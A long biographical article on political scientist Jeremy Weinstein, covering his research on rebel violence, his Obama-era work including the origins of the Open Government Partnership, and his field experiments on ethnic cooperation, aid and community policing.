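# Jeremy Weinstein: civil war scholar, Obama official and Harvard Kennedy School dean

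## How did Weinstein come to study civil war, and what did he find?

Jeremy M. Weinstein is an American political scientist and, since July 2024, the dean of Harvard Kennedy School (HKS), Harvard's graduate school of public policy and government. He became known for his research on civil war. In *Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein 2006), he asked why some rebel groups abuse civilians while others hold back, and traced the difference to the resources a group has when it starts.

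He taught at Stanford University from 2004 until Harvard hired him, gaining tenure in 2009 and becoming a full professor in 2015. He left twice to work in the Obama administration. According to his curriculum vitae (Weinstein, 2015), he was a director at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign and security policy, from 2009 to 2011, and chief of staff and then deputy to the ambassador at the US Mission to the United Nations from 2013 to 2015. He later created Stanford Impact Labs, which funds teams of researchers and practitioners working on social problems, and directed it from 2019 to 2024, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Jeremy Weinstein*.

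In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing is believing*, Weinstein traced his sense of what governments can do to people to his grandfather, a Canadian businessman. His grandfather came home "a different person" and lost his business after treatment by Donald Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who took part in the CIA's mind-control programme MKUltra.

In 1995, as an undergraduate at Swarthmore College, Weinstein spent nine months in South Africa, where he lived with a family in the township of Gugulethu and taught a high-school course on democracy while the country was still drafting its constitution. After his BA in 1997, he began a doctorate in political economy and government at Harvard, which he completed in 2003. He spent the summer of 1998 on the NSC's four-person Africa team, hoping to work on transitions to democracy. But while he was there, Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border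 war, Rwanda and Uganda invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and bombers struck the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

### The question and the fieldwork

The next summer Weinstein went from tent to tent in refugee camps in Zambia, asking people why they had left home. He told the Harvard Gazette that many armed movements in the region claimed to fight for ordinary citizens, yet tens of thousands of those citizens were fleeing, some walking 1,000 kilometres. That mismatch led to his dissertation, which developed into *Inside Rebellion*.

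He told Harvard Kennedy School that he put together a committee from both sides of his interests. Robert Bates, an authority on the political economy of Africa, chaired it, and Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, joined him. Then he spent 18 months in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, travelling alone or with a local graduate student, and interviewed nearly 200 former fighters and civilians. In Peru some of the rebels were still active. One evening his research assistant told him that they knew he was there and disliked it, and the two left for Lima in the middle of the night.

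Three countries are a lot for one dissertation, but Walt thought they were necessary because a theory of rebel behaviour has to explain more than one type of rebel organisation. Weinstein also argues that differences in state power cannot account for differences in how the rebels behaved, because in all three countries the state was weak enough for rebels to build a rural base and strong enough to threaten them.

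Weinstein uses "violence" to mean both the amount, such as how many killings, abductions and rapes a group commits, and the character, which can be selective or indiscriminate. Violence is selective when a group picks out people who threaten it, so that a villager who cooperates can expect to live, and indiscriminate when cooperating doesn't make a villager any safer.

### How endowments lead to violence

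Weinstein starts with the problem of recruiting rebels. Rebellion is dangerous, and people who stay at home also benefit from the new regime if the rebels win, so they have reason to let others fight. Leaders can use two kinds of resources to overcome this problem. An economic endowment is the money and goods a group can draw on when it starts, such as minerals, drugs or foreign support. A social endowment is the shared beliefs, identities and networks that tie leaders to possible followers.

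Leaders also cannot tell which volunteers are "investors", who will make sacrifices now for rewards after victory, and which are "consumers", who want to gain something quickly. Only the volunteers themselves know. A poor group screens out consumers almost by accident because it can offer only promises, though it still needs social ties for anyone to believe them. A group that can pay on the spot attracts consumers. Weinstein calls the poor group of investors an activist rebellion and the rich group of consumers an opportunistic rebellion.

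Weinstein argues that competition keeps rich rebel groups from turning away people who join for pay and recruiting patiently among believers instead. Where money is easy to find, almost anyone can launch a rebellion, and leaders who pay can raise a force sooner than leaders who must first win people over. The paying groups crowd out the others. Much of the argument depends on this competition, since without it money would be useful to rebels but wouldn't prevent them from holding out for believers.

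The recruits then limit what their leaders can enforce. A commander of activists can delegate authority to local units because the fighters share norms and will police one another. A commander of opportunists has to tolerate looting because his men joined partly to loot and will leave if he stops them.

Activist groups can strike bargains with villagers over food and information. Opportunistic groups cannot credibly promise to behave, so they take what they need by force. They also lack the local ties they need to learn who is informing for the government, so they punish the wrong people. Villagers resist, the rebels retaliate, and more people are killed. Weinstein expects the pattern to last, because a group with a bad reputation has trouble attracting better recruits. Activist groups can become opportunistic after a shock, and they seldom recover.

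Weinstein linked rebel brutality to material strength. Rival accounts linked it to weakness, with groups killing civilians to show resolve when they are losing, or because they cannot control the territory they operate in.

### Four rebel groups

| Group | Main starting endowment | Weinstein's class | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda, 1981–86 | Ethnic ties | Activist | Selective |
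| Renamo, Mozambique, 1976–92 | Foreign patron | Opportunistic | Indiscriminate and brutal; rebels did the vast majority of the killing |
| Shining Path, national organisation, Peru, 1980–92 | Ideology | Activist | Selective; no significant difference between rebel and state killings |
| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga committee, Peru, from 1980 | Drug trade | Opportunistic | Selective at first, later indiscriminate; rebels killed more than the state |

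A Ugandan villager whom Weinstein calls Samuel described life near the National Resistance Army. The rebels had villagers elect councils to run local affairs, and the councils could report a misbehaving fighter to his commander, who would punish him. The rebels also killed informers who refused political re-education, and warned Samuel's father that if he reported them, they would kill him and his children. But villagers could learn the rules and survive by following them.

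A Mozambican Weinstein calls Luis had no such rules to follow. When Renamo first came to his village, in 1979, its fighters cut off a local leader's ear, publicly killed seven people they accused of having relatives on the government's side, and took boys away. They came back in 1982 and burned down every house. Luis understood what they were fighting for but could not make sense of their brutality.

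Later research has examined how foreign patrons like Renamo's affect the treatment of civilians. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, agree with Weinstein that foreign money encourages abuse, but they give a different reason. A leader funded from abroad does not need to collect food and taxes from villagers, so he has less reason to win their goodwill, even if all his recruits are devoted believers. Salehyan and his colleagues also argue that the sponsor's identity matters, since democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies care more about atrocities than other sponsors do. On this view, Renamo's conduct had something to do with its sponsors as well as its recruits, and Weinstein's claim that outside support leads to abuse needs to account for who provides the support.

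Weinstein lists the Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, with the Ugandans as a group that showed restraint. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate he uses of 69,280 deaths in the war, and with his own statement that the national organisation "adopted violence as a strategy for cleansing the countryside". He argues that the group's leaders directed the killing, that fighters carried it out systematically, and that the organisation punished mistakes severely.

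That defence works for the character of the violence but much less well for the amount. Weinstein's central finding is that groups from poor settings choose their victims and also commit far fewer abuses. The national Shining Path chose its victims but killed a great many of them. The number depended on doctrine, meaning whom the leaders wanted dead, and Weinstein deliberately puts doctrine in the background. He grants that ideas and leaders matter, but he thinks starting conditions explain which ones become prominent. Even if he is right, his theory is better at explaining whether leaders control the violence than how much of it they order.

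Weinstein's neatest comparison also comes from Peru. The Upper Huallaga committee belonged to the same party and fought the same state as the rest of the Shining Path, but it lived off the drug trade and became known for indiscipline and for mistreating the people under its control. A difference in national ideology cannot explain that. The timing doesn't quite fit his theory, because the committee's violence was selective at first, and a theory about starting conditions would predict trouble from the beginning. Weinstein can answer that disciplined groups sometimes become less disciplined, but the more often that happens, the less a group's origins explain its behavior compared with events during the war.

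### Does money always spoil a rebellion?

The book won the American Political Science Association's William H. Riker award for the best book on political economy, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Jeremy M. Weinstein named dean of Harvard Kennedy School* (2024). Its case studies have held up better than its statistics. In 2013 Weinstein received the Karl Deutsch Award, which goes to younger scholars of international relations and peace research.

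Weinstein also tested his theory more widely, using data on civil wars since 1945. Deaths were higher where rebels financed themselves with contraband or where outsiders intervened on their side, which fits the theory. But these results add little to the evidence from his interviews. The data count all combat-related deaths, including those for which governments were responsible, rather than just civilians killed by rebels. The analysis also has no measure of social endowments, which are half of the theory. And the theory is about the founding of rebel groups, but it is unclear whether foreign backers were present then or arrived in mid-war.

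Staniland (2012), in *Organizing Insurgency*, posed a sharper challenge by comparing Kashmiri insurgent groups that all received substantial money, training and support from Pakistan between 1988 and 2003. Some kept control of their members and others fell apart, though they should have looked much alike if outside money attracts opportunists who ruin discipline. Staniland attributes this difference to the social networks from which each group grew. In a passage quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, Staniland concludes that organisations with strong earlier ties can take in large resources quickly "without losing discipline".

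This challenges the crowding-out step, because a group can evidently have money and keep its solidarity. Weinstein has a partial reply. He limited his theory to rebels who want to capture the central government (56 per cent of rebel groups since 1945, by the count he cites), and the Kashmiris were fighting to leave India. But the reply is weak, because the hiring problem looks the same whether recruits are meant to capture the capital or secede from it. The safer conclusion from the two works is that money is dangerous to groups with weak social ties, which is a narrower claim than the one in *Inside Rebellion*.

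More recent research has tested whether wealth also hurts a rebellion's chances of success, as it should if paid recruits are less committed and quicker to desert. Data on how rebel groups around the world recruited between 1989 and 2011 do not support this. Groups that relied more on ideology than on pay were neither more nor less likely to win or to reach a negotiated settlement, and a group's fighting capacity was a much better predictor of how it fared. One likely reason is that groups that recruit on ideology often stay too small to win, and committed ideologues make compromise harder. The same line of work has found that a group's resources do not always show how it recruits, which weakens the first step in Weinstein's argument. His claim about civilians could still be true, since a group can mistreat villagers and still win.

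### The Sierra Leone survey

Interviews in four settings could not establish whether discipline affects abuse or merely accompanies it. To test this, Weinstein needed many fighting units within one war. He and Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist then at Columbia University, found them in Sierra Leone, where a civil war of more than a decade had ended in 2002. *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2006) draws on interviews with 1,043 former combatants from all five factions, conducted between June and August 2003. The largest factions were the Revolutionary United Front, the main rebel group, and the Civil Defence Forces, a militia that fought against it.

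Interviewers worked in randomly chosen places. They asked each person about one randomly chosen period of the war so that answers would not mix different periods. Humphreys and Weinstein then grouped people who had served in the same faction, area and period, and treated each group as a fighting unit. Most units had between 5 and 15 respondents.

They could not ask fighters directly who had killed whom, because a war crimes tribunal was starting work and fighters feared it. Fewer than 8 per cent admitted that unarmed villages had been a target, although villages were a major target in the war. So they asked eight indirect questions, such as how the unit got its food and whether a fighter who raped, robbed or mutilated a civilian could expect punishment. From the answers they built an index of abuse from 0 to 1, and they tested eight hypotheses against it.

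| Factor | Expected effect on abuse | Alone | With other factors controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty of the district | More | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fighting in one's home area | Less | Less | No clear effect |
| Same ethnic group as local civilians | Less | Less | No clear effect |
| Dominance over rival forces nearby | Less | Less, in one of two tests | No clear effect |
| Recruits promised money or diamonds | More | More | More, in six of eight models |
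| Friends, family and neighbours in the unit | Less | Less | No clear effect |
| Ethnic mixing within the unit | More | More | More |
| Internal discipline | Less | Less | Less, in every model |

Surprisingly, Humphreys and Weinstein found almost no link between local ties and abuse when they compared units within the same faction. Across all factions, units whose members all came from the area scored about 0.2 lower on the abuse index than units made up entirely of outsiders, a large gap when the average score was between 0.22 and 0.25. Most of that gap arose because the Civil Defence Forces were both more local and less abusive than the rebels. That contrast would have led anyone watching the war to conclude that men do not brutalise their own neighbours. The link between shared ethnicity and lower abuse also nearly disappeared within factions.

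Weaker discipline was associated with more abuse in every test. In the full models, a drop of one standard deviation in discipline goes with a rise of roughly 0.13 to 0.16 in abuse. An equivalent shift toward recruits who were promised money or diamonds goes with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.04. The small number matters because recruitment is the distinctive part of Weinstein's theory, but it probably understates the effect. If bad recruits cause weak discipline, holding discipline constant hides most of the harm they do.

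The survey measured discipline by asking whether fighters would be punished for offences inside the unit, such as stealing from a comrade, and it measured abuse partly by asking whether they would be punished for offences against civilians. A respondent who thought his commander was strict might give the same answer to both, which could make the link between discipline and abuse look stronger than it was. Humphreys and Weinstein checked this by rebuilding the abuse index without the punishment questions. Discipline still predicted abuse, but its coefficient fell to about 30 to 40 per cent of its former size, and the link between abuse and material recruitment became weak. The rebuilt index is a different measure, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but some of the original relationship probably came from the wording of the questions.

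The model also assumes that abuse benefits the individual fighter but harms the group. Humphreys and Weinstein acknowledge that where leaders want civilians dead, as in a genocide, discipline helps them carry out the killing, and the most orderly units may be the most lethal. They therefore do not expect their findings to apply to mass killing. The same reservation applies to much of what the Shining Path did in Peru.

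Two findings from Sierra Leone fit the resource argument less well. First, diamond wealth in an area generally had no relationship with abuse, and the rebels behaved comparatively well around the diamond fields of Kono. This does not refute Weinstein's theory, which concerns how a group recruits rather than where it operates, but it does not support it either. Second, many fighters had never volunteered. In the average unit, more than a third of the respondents had been abducted, and a theory about investors and consumers does not describe them. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that leaders who rely on kidnapped recruits may mix ethnic groups on purpose, to make it harder for the recruits to escape together. In that case, the ethnic mixing that predicts abuse would be a result of the leaders' predatory aims and not an independent cause.

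Who designed the disorder mattered to prosecutors, who were then deciding whom to hold responsible for the war's atrocities. Humphreys and Weinstein warned them not to assume that the organisations were well run, with orders coming from the top. Commanders might have let their organisations fall into chaos or might have built them that way, and the researchers could not tell which from the survey.

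*Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2008) found that poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation predicted joining both the rebels and the forces that fought them, which makes it hard to read any of these factors simply as a grievance against the government. *Disentangling the Determinants of Successful Demobilization and Reintegration* (Weinstein and Humphreys 2005) found no evidence that fighters who went through the internationally funded demobilisation programme won acceptance at home more easily than fighters who skipped it. How abusive a fighter's old unit had been mattered most for acceptance.

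## What did he do in the Obama administration?

Weinstein joined Barack Obama's campaign as a foreign policy adviser in 2006, when it was getting organised. He had already worked on John Kerry's presidential campaign while he was a new assistant professor. In The Stanford Daily's *Q&A with Jeremy Weinstein* (2015), he said that he does better social science when policymakers' questions shape it. After Obama won in 2008, Weinstein served on the transition team, in one group on national security policy and another that reviewed the foreign aid agencies. In 2009 he became director for development and democracy at the National Security Council, where he had spent a summer as a graduate student.

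Weinstein claimed more credit for some of this work than for the rest in his biography for *Opening up Government*, a talk he gave at Stanford soon after leaving the White House. He "led" the White House's efforts against international corruption, which included a G-20 action plan, a law requiring disclosures from extractive companies, and the Open Government Partnership. He was "centrally involved" in Obama's 2010 Policy Directive on Global Development and in related efforts to strengthen USAID, the US aid agency. He also had a "significant role" in the response to the Arab Spring, working on Egypt, Tunisia, Bahrain, Syria and Yemen.

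Weinstein's part in the 2010 development policy is documented, but the account is his own and doesn't identify any decision he made. His part in the Open Government Partnership is easier to establish because other people who were there have described it.

### How the Open Government Partnership began

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) is an international coalition of governments that make public commitments on transparency and citizen participation. Nathaniel Heller of Global Integrity, a non-profit that assesses how countries are governed, joined some of the early discussions and wrote about them in 2011. He traced the idea to a small group of campaigners, donors and US officials in the summer of 2010. He named two of the officials, Weinstein and Samantha Power, a former journalist and scholar of genocide who was then also at the NSC.

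Power told a similar story in January 2013, in remarks transcribed in E Pluribus Unum's *Samantha Power*. She recalled that Weinstein "used to come and knock on my door" about open government, and that she didn't understand the idea until she heard a few examples. This is better evidence than the praise officials usually give one another, because Weinstein had been back at Stanford for more than a year and Power describes herself as slower than he was to see the point.

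In September 2010 Obama challenged other leaders at the UN General Assembly to return in a year with specific commitments to more open government. Heller wrote that the White House was copying its Nuclear Security Summit, where a similar call had worked well. A group of donors, the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, helped the White House find reformers around the world. On 21 January 2011 ministers and activists met next door to the West Wing for a day and a half.

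Weinstein described the meeting in *Transforming Multilateralism*, a 2013 essay that OGP republished. At the start of the meeting, Brazil's comptroller general talked about random audits of city spending, and an Indian activist showed pictures of village murals listing everyone who received money from government programmes, so that neighbours could spot people who had moved away and were still being paid.

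The group then argued about whether to admit every country. Weinstein thought international bodies open to everyone often settle for whatever the least cooperative country will accept, and the group decided to admit only governments that met minimum standards. He accepted that OGP might therefore have no effect on the world's most closed governments.

They also disagreed about whether all members should make the same promises. Uniform promises would have let OGP set high standards on the most important issues, but the group let each country write its own promises with its citizens. Nobody proposed a binding treaty, because treaties such as the UN Convention Against Corruption already existed and the group didn't think treaties alone made governments comply. Instead, independent reviewers would report publicly on each member's progress.

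Weinstein's essay mostly describes what "we" decided, so it doesn't separate his proposals from anyone else's. Others certainly did much of the work. Heller thought OGP took shape only after the donors provided a staff member, Julie McCarthy, to run it day to day. Maria Otero and Caroline Mauldin of the State Department wrote in *Innovating Government on a Global Stage*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that governments had to find their own reformers, many of them career officials deep in a bureaucracy. Weinstein helped start the project inside the White House and was one of many people who designed it.

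Eight governments and nine civil society organisations launched OGP on 20 September 2011, only eight months after the meeting. Sasaki (2011) complained in *Democracy Building 2.0* that a movement for openness had hardly been transparent about its own conception. Heller agreed that public communication had been poor, but blamed haste and a lack of staff rather than secrecy. He also reported that the steering committee had selected itself, which insiders called OGP's "original sin".

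### How it works

To join the Open Government Partnership, a government must earn at least 75 per cent of the available points on fiscal transparency, access to information, disclosure of officials' assets and citizen engagement. The partnership takes the scores from outside organisations. Seventy-nine countries passed at the start. Heller objected that some of the data were patchy and that the figures on asset disclosure came from a one-off exercise, so a government that had since reformed could still fail. According to the partnership's *OGP National Handbook* (2025), applicants now also undergo a "Values Check" based on two indicators from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political systems.

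Members then write commitments with civil society. Until 2026 they had to bundle these into national action plans lasting two or four years. The first US plan contained 26 initiatives, according to the White House's *Open Government Initiative Blog*. Under rules that took effect on 4 February 2026, governments can submit single commitments at any time, provided each lasts between one and six years, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026). They still need a regular forum for talking to civil society and must give reasons for their responses to its suggestions. OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism assesses the process and the results.

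Governments that fall short face two sets of penalties:

| Step | No active commitment | Basic failure to work with civil society, or no progress on any commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 12 months: a notice and an offer of help | First time: public review |
| 2 | After 2 years: a public watch list | Second time running: probation, with no vote or leadership posts |
| 3 | After 3 years: inactive status, with no vote or leadership posts | Third time running: removal, unless OGP extends the probation |
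| 4 | After 4 years: automatic removal | |

These penalties take effect slowly. A country stays active as long as its national executive leads one live commitment. OGP restarted the count toward inactivity for every member in February 2026, so it cannot remove any of them for inactivity before February 2030. Its reviewers have stopped assessing new action plans during 2026 while they revise their methods, but they still report on the results of older plans.

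The Open Government Partnership (OGP) handles democratic backsliding separately, partly through a complaints procedure called the Response Policy. In April 2026 it announced Georgia's permanent suspension after a review under that policy. Such suspensions are unusual. About five years after the launch, one of the early organisers acknowledged in OGP's *The Magic in the Room* that critics found the process "light on sticks, and heavy on carrots".

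### Do governments keep their commitments?

By July 2026 reviewers had judged 57 per cent of 4,252 government commitments to be substantially or fully complete, according to the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Data Dashboard*. Of the 3,377 commitments they had assessed for early results, only 15 per cent had made government significantly more open.

Part of the explanation is what governments choose to promise. Reviewers thought 43 per cent of commitments had the potential to change the status quo. The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Annual Report* (2026) puts the average share of "highly ambitious" commitments at just 18 per cent.

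The decision in 2011 to let each country choose its own reforms meant that governments could pick easy ones, and the United States seems to have done so. Schuman (2025), in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, noted that the US had met many of its objectives, but that most were tasks the government had already set for itself rather than goals it had agreed with civil society. The next administration rolled back some of what had been done.

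Some commitments have had large effects. OGP's reviewers credited more transparent procurement in Nigeria with saving the federal government about $155 million in the first half of 2025. Nigeria also created a public register of who really controls companies, which helped enforcement agencies recover more than $105 million in 2024. But OGP chose these examples to show its value, and Nigeria might have made some of the reforms anyway. It is hard to know how often members would have reformed without OGP, because its entry rules favour governments that are already fairly open. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore overstate OGP's effect.

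Outside assessments of OGP have been fairly positive. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to Obama's party, found significant successes as OGP neared its fifth anniversary, but thought it faced an important transition. Piotrowski, Berliner and Ingrams (2022) also judged it favourably in *The power of partnership in open government*, despite early fears that it would be toothless.

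In his essay, Weinstein set the harder test of how many citizens see concrete improvements in their lives. Rakesh Rajani, who ran the Tanzanian organisation Twaweza, had proposed the same test on OGP's first anniversary, and gave it "at best a one in five chance" of reaching its full potential. Twaweza had backed a project that let Tanzanians report broken water points by mobile phone. The project featured in OGP's launch film, but it largely failed because people didn't believe that reporting would make a difference. OGP's main performance figures measure what governments do, so they don't show how many citizens' lives have improved.

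### The United States leaves

In November 2026 the Open Government Partnership (OGP) had 73 member countries and more than 135 local governments, according to its *15 Years of OGP*. The United States had already left. Edward Forst, the head of the General Services Administration, which managed US participation, withdrew the country in a letter dated 15 January 2026. He rejected the idea that any outside body could judge an elected American government, accused OGP of promoting "divisive ideological agendas", and complained that US taxpayers had given it more than $5.6 million without significant benefit.

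Forst also called OGP "demonstrably ineffective" and argued that governments use it to appear to reform without making any meaningful improvements. That is too sweeping, since the reviewers found that hundreds of commitments have made governments significantly more open. But the large majority have not, and the American experience that Schuman described is close to Forst's complaint. Forst's point about sovereignty is weaker because, as OGP replied, membership creates no legal obligations and governments control the content of their own reforms.

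The withdrawal also ended a complaint against the US government. Eleven American civil society organisations had sent OGP a letter of concern in March 2025, and OGP notified the government that August (Open Government Partnership, 2025). OGP closed the case in February 2026 because its Response Policy covers only members (Open Government Partnership, 2026). A government can thus end a review by leaving, which is hard to prevent in a voluntary organisation.

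### At the UN mission

Weinstein returned to Stanford in 2011 and directed its Center for African Studies until 2013. That September he took leave again to become chief of staff to Power, the new US ambassador to the United Nations. He was her principal policy adviser, according to CDDRL's *Ambassador to UN taps FSI's Weinstein as top adviser*, and helped her manage a staff of about 150. He also advised her on political strategy and the media.

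After about a year he moved to Washington as her deputy, a job that mostly involved making policy inside the US government. The job gave him a seat on the NSC's Deputies Committee, made up mostly of the second-ranking officials in their departments. It ranks between the staff who prepare policy and the cabinet-level Principals Committee, which advises the president and includes the secretaries of state and defense, the national security adviser and, under Obama, the UN ambassador.

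Weinstein told The Stanford Daily that the principals met about three times a week and the deputies met every day, in a "windowless, airless room" in the basement of the West Wing. The deputies guided the rest of the government and framed the decisions that went up to the cabinet and the president. He described each policy option as a highly uncertain hypothesis about how a choice would affect the world. He thought the process was rigorous even when people disliked the results, though he was defending a committee he had just left.

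He described Ebola in more detail than any other crisis. In the summer of 2014 the disease was spreading from rural parts of West Africa into cities, and forecasts showed it could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Obama decided to send the military to set up field hospitals and laboratories. The UN mission then used that decision to press other countries for help, and brought Tom Frieden, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to New York to brief more than 190 governments.

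Weinstein, a former official judging his own administration, largely credited the president's leadership and the international response for how quickly the epidemic ended. He described what "we" did, and the only individual decision in his account is Obama's.

In his account of Syria, he blamed Russia's veto for the Security Council's failure to act and did not say what he himself had argued for. The refugee crisis that followed would later shape his research. The Harvard Gazette also lists Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal among the crises of his time in government. Weinstein's seat on the Deputies Committee gave him a voice on issues like these, but it is not evidence that he changed the outcome.

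Power told the Gazette that he brought an "encyclopedic, academic rigor" to government and made it useful in meetings and in crises. She also said that he "can see a blank slate and have a vision" for what to build there. Power was his former boss and a longtime colleague, and she was speaking for a profile of him as a new Harvard dean, so her praise is best read as a friendly reference. OGP best supports her remark about the blank slate, because he was urging her to take an interest in open government before the organisation existed.

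## What did he learn about development and migration, and why did he found Stanford Impact Labs?

Weinstein's studies of civil war relied mostly on interviews and surveys, but in his research on development he turned to experiments, which give better evidence of cause and effect. He began this work before joining the Obama administration and continued it after leaving, always in teams and often with the government or charity that ran the programme being studied.

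### Why do mixed neighbourhoods cooperate less?

Places with many ethnic groups tend to have worse public services. Habyarimana, Humphreys, Daniel Posner (a political scientist then at UCLA) and Weinstein tried to find out why in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007). They recruited 300 randomly chosen residents of a slum in Kampala, Uganda's capital, where security, rubbish collection and drainage depend almost entirely on what local people contribute.

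People in mixed neighbourhoods might want different services, or care less about neighbours from other groups. They might find it harder to work together, or to find someone who doesn't do his share. They might also expect punishment for letting down their own group but not for letting down others. Any of these could explain a blocked drain, so the team designed a separate test for each.

In the most revealing test, a player sat at a computer showing photographs of two other residents. The player received ten 100-shilling coins, together worth about 60 US cents or roughly a day's income, and privately divided them among himself and the other two. In some rounds the recipients could not see who was giving. A player who favoured his own group in those rounds presumably did so because he cared more about its members, since nobody would know whom to blame. In other rounds the recipients saw the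 giver's photograph, so any extra favouritism probably arose because the player knew he could be identified.

When nobody could see them, players were generous, giving each recipient about 230 shillings, but they gave no more to their own group than to others. The team classed 40 per cent of players as "egoists" because they always chose the most selfish option in another version of the game. When recipients could see them, egoists gave members of their own group between 23 and 52 shillings more than they gave others, depending on how the team defined a group.

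| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups want different services | Survey of priorities | Almost no difference between groups |
| People care more about their own group | Dividing money unseen | No favouritism |
| Members of a group work together better | Pairs solve a puzzle by talking | 48 per cent of same-group pairs succeeded, against 38 per cent of mixed pairs, a gap that could be chance |
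| Members of a group can find one another | Residents search for a stranger | 43 per cent found a stranger from their own group, and 28 per cent one from another group |
| Members of a group fear one another's disapproval | Dividing money in view | Egoists favoured their own group |

The main weakness is that nobody could punish a stingy player in the money game. Habyarimana and colleagues assumed that players brought their everyday fear of disapproval to the game. They checked this with a second game, in which two players chose whether to cooperate and a third could sometimes pay to punish them. The threat of punishment raised cooperation among egoists from 50 to 60 per cent, as the team expected, but the increase was no larger within ethnic groups than between them. Sharing an ethnic group raised cooperation by 18 percentage points when there was no punisher, but made no difference when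 there was one.

That result complicates the team's explanation, but a hopeful reading is that a neutral enforcer can give a mixed neighbourhood some of what a uniform one already has. The team drew a similar lesson for policy. If people cooperate because they expect to meet again and be held to account, it makes more sense to help ethnic groups meet and share information than to separate them. Separation might improve services if the groups simply disliked helping one another.

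The four researchers developed the work into a book, *Coethnicity* (2009), which won an award for the best book in comparative politics. They listed their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Weinstein contributed.

### Can aid teach villages to cooperate?

Donors were already spending heavily on programmes based on the idea that outsiders can build cooperation. In community-driven reconstruction, villagers elect a council, which spends a grant on projects the villagers choose. By one estimate, the World Bank alone was lending more than $2 billion a year for programmes of this general kind.

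In *Can Development Aid Contribute to Social Cohesion after Civil War?* (2009), Weinstein, Humphreys and James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, studied a development aid programme in northern Liberia, where the war had driven 85 per cent of people from their homes. They used a randomised field experiment, which tests a programme in a real setting and chooses who receives it by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, grouped more than 400 villages into 83 communities and chose 42 of them by public lottery, with the chiefs watching. Each chosen community elected a council, which spent $2,000 to $4,000 on a quick project and about $17,000 on a larger one.

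People who have just been through an aid programme know what donors like to hear, so the researchers tested what villagers did with real money. About half a year after the programme ended, a Liberian organisation that had played no part in it offered every community up to $420 for a new project. The amount depended on 24 randomly chosen adults in each community, who received about $5 each, close to a week's wages, and decided in secret how much of it to give to the project. The researchers multiplied each gift by two or five.

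In the communities that had been through the programme, 71 per cent of players gave everything, compared with 62 per cent elsewhere. The programme raised average giving about as much as multiplying gifts by five instead of two. Part of this may be luck, because the lottery happened to choose fewer town neighbourhoods, where people gave less. After Fearon and colleagues allowed for that and for a change they had made to the rules, the programme's effect on the money each community earned fell from 6.5 percentage points to 4.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

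The programme did less for living standards. A longer report, *Development Assistance, Institution Building, and Social Cohesion after Civil War* (Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein, 2009), found that school attendance was about four points higher and that households owned more chickens, but found no general improvement in access to services. Support for democratic practices was hardly any stronger. The trial also couldn't separate the effect of electing a council from the effect of the money, because every winning community got both.

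A later analysis made the main finding much narrower. In about half the communities, the researchers had chosen only women to play. Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein (2015) reported in *How Does Development Assistance Affect Collective Action Capacity?* that the programme increased giving only where men and women played together. Green notes in *Development Assistance and Collective Action Capacity* that women in all-women groups gave more than anyone else, whether or not their community had been through the programme.

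Fearon told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a community may not use a new ability to cooperate if its existing institutions are enough. On this account, the women already had their own networks, and the programme helped only with problems that men and women had to solve together. Fearon and Humphreys (2017), in *Why do women co-operate more in women's groups?*, add that women seemed to value cooperation for its own sake more when they played with other women.

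A similar programme in neighbouring Sierra Leone had less success than a donor who had read only the first Liberian paper would have expected. In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) found that it improved local public services in the short run but had no lasting effect on how communities raised money or made decisions, or on whether women took part.

### Why did community policing fail?

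Weinstein's policing project tested community policing in six countries at once. Officers patrol on foot, hold public meetings and work on the problems residents raise. This is supposed to make residents trust the police more and tell them more, which helps the police prevent crime and earns them further trust. Early results from Chicago in the 1990s were encouraging, and police forces on six continents took up the idea. But in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) found only 43 randomised trials of community policing's components, about three-quarters of them from the United States, Britain and Australia.

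They ran their own trials with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. Each force worked with researchers on a local version, which was introduced in randomly chosen areas. The programmes covered 516 areas with about nine million people. The teams agreed beforehand on common measures and a joint analysis, so that nobody could report only the favourable results later. Afterwards they surveyed 18,382 citizens and 874 police officers.

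Crime did not fall in any of the six places, and citizens did not trust the police more or cooperate with them more. The combined estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small improvements. A few secondary measures did improve. People in Liberia and Pakistan, for example, thought better of the police's intentions, but they did not report more crime as a result.

The police had done only part of what they planned, holding many meetings but hardly increasing foot patrols. In the Philippines, the provincial officer who had championed the project won a promotion and left within weeks. In Pakistan, officers rotated every month on average and followed up fewer than a quarter of the problems that residents chose. One Pakistani officer said it was unfair to expect him to behave well in meetings when he had patrolled all night, travelled to a court in Lahore at his own expense and not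 eaten since morning. In the Ugandan study areas, only one police station in ten received a monthly fuel allowance.

So the trials show what happens when a police force with few resources agrees to do community policing, but they don't test community policing done thoroughly. The programmes also lasted only 6 to 17 months, while Chicago's ran for years. But Blair and colleagues had expected their partners to be keener than most police forces because they had volunteered, so defenders of the policy have to explain why a typical force would do better.

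Working with the police also raised an ethical problem, since some of these forces had records of corruption and abuse. The researchers screened police units, often sent monitors, and set limits beyond which they would pull out. In the Philippines they chose a province with little drug trafficking to avoid the national police's violent drug war. These precautions reduced the danger to residents, but the researchers were still helping forces that many residents had good reason to fear.

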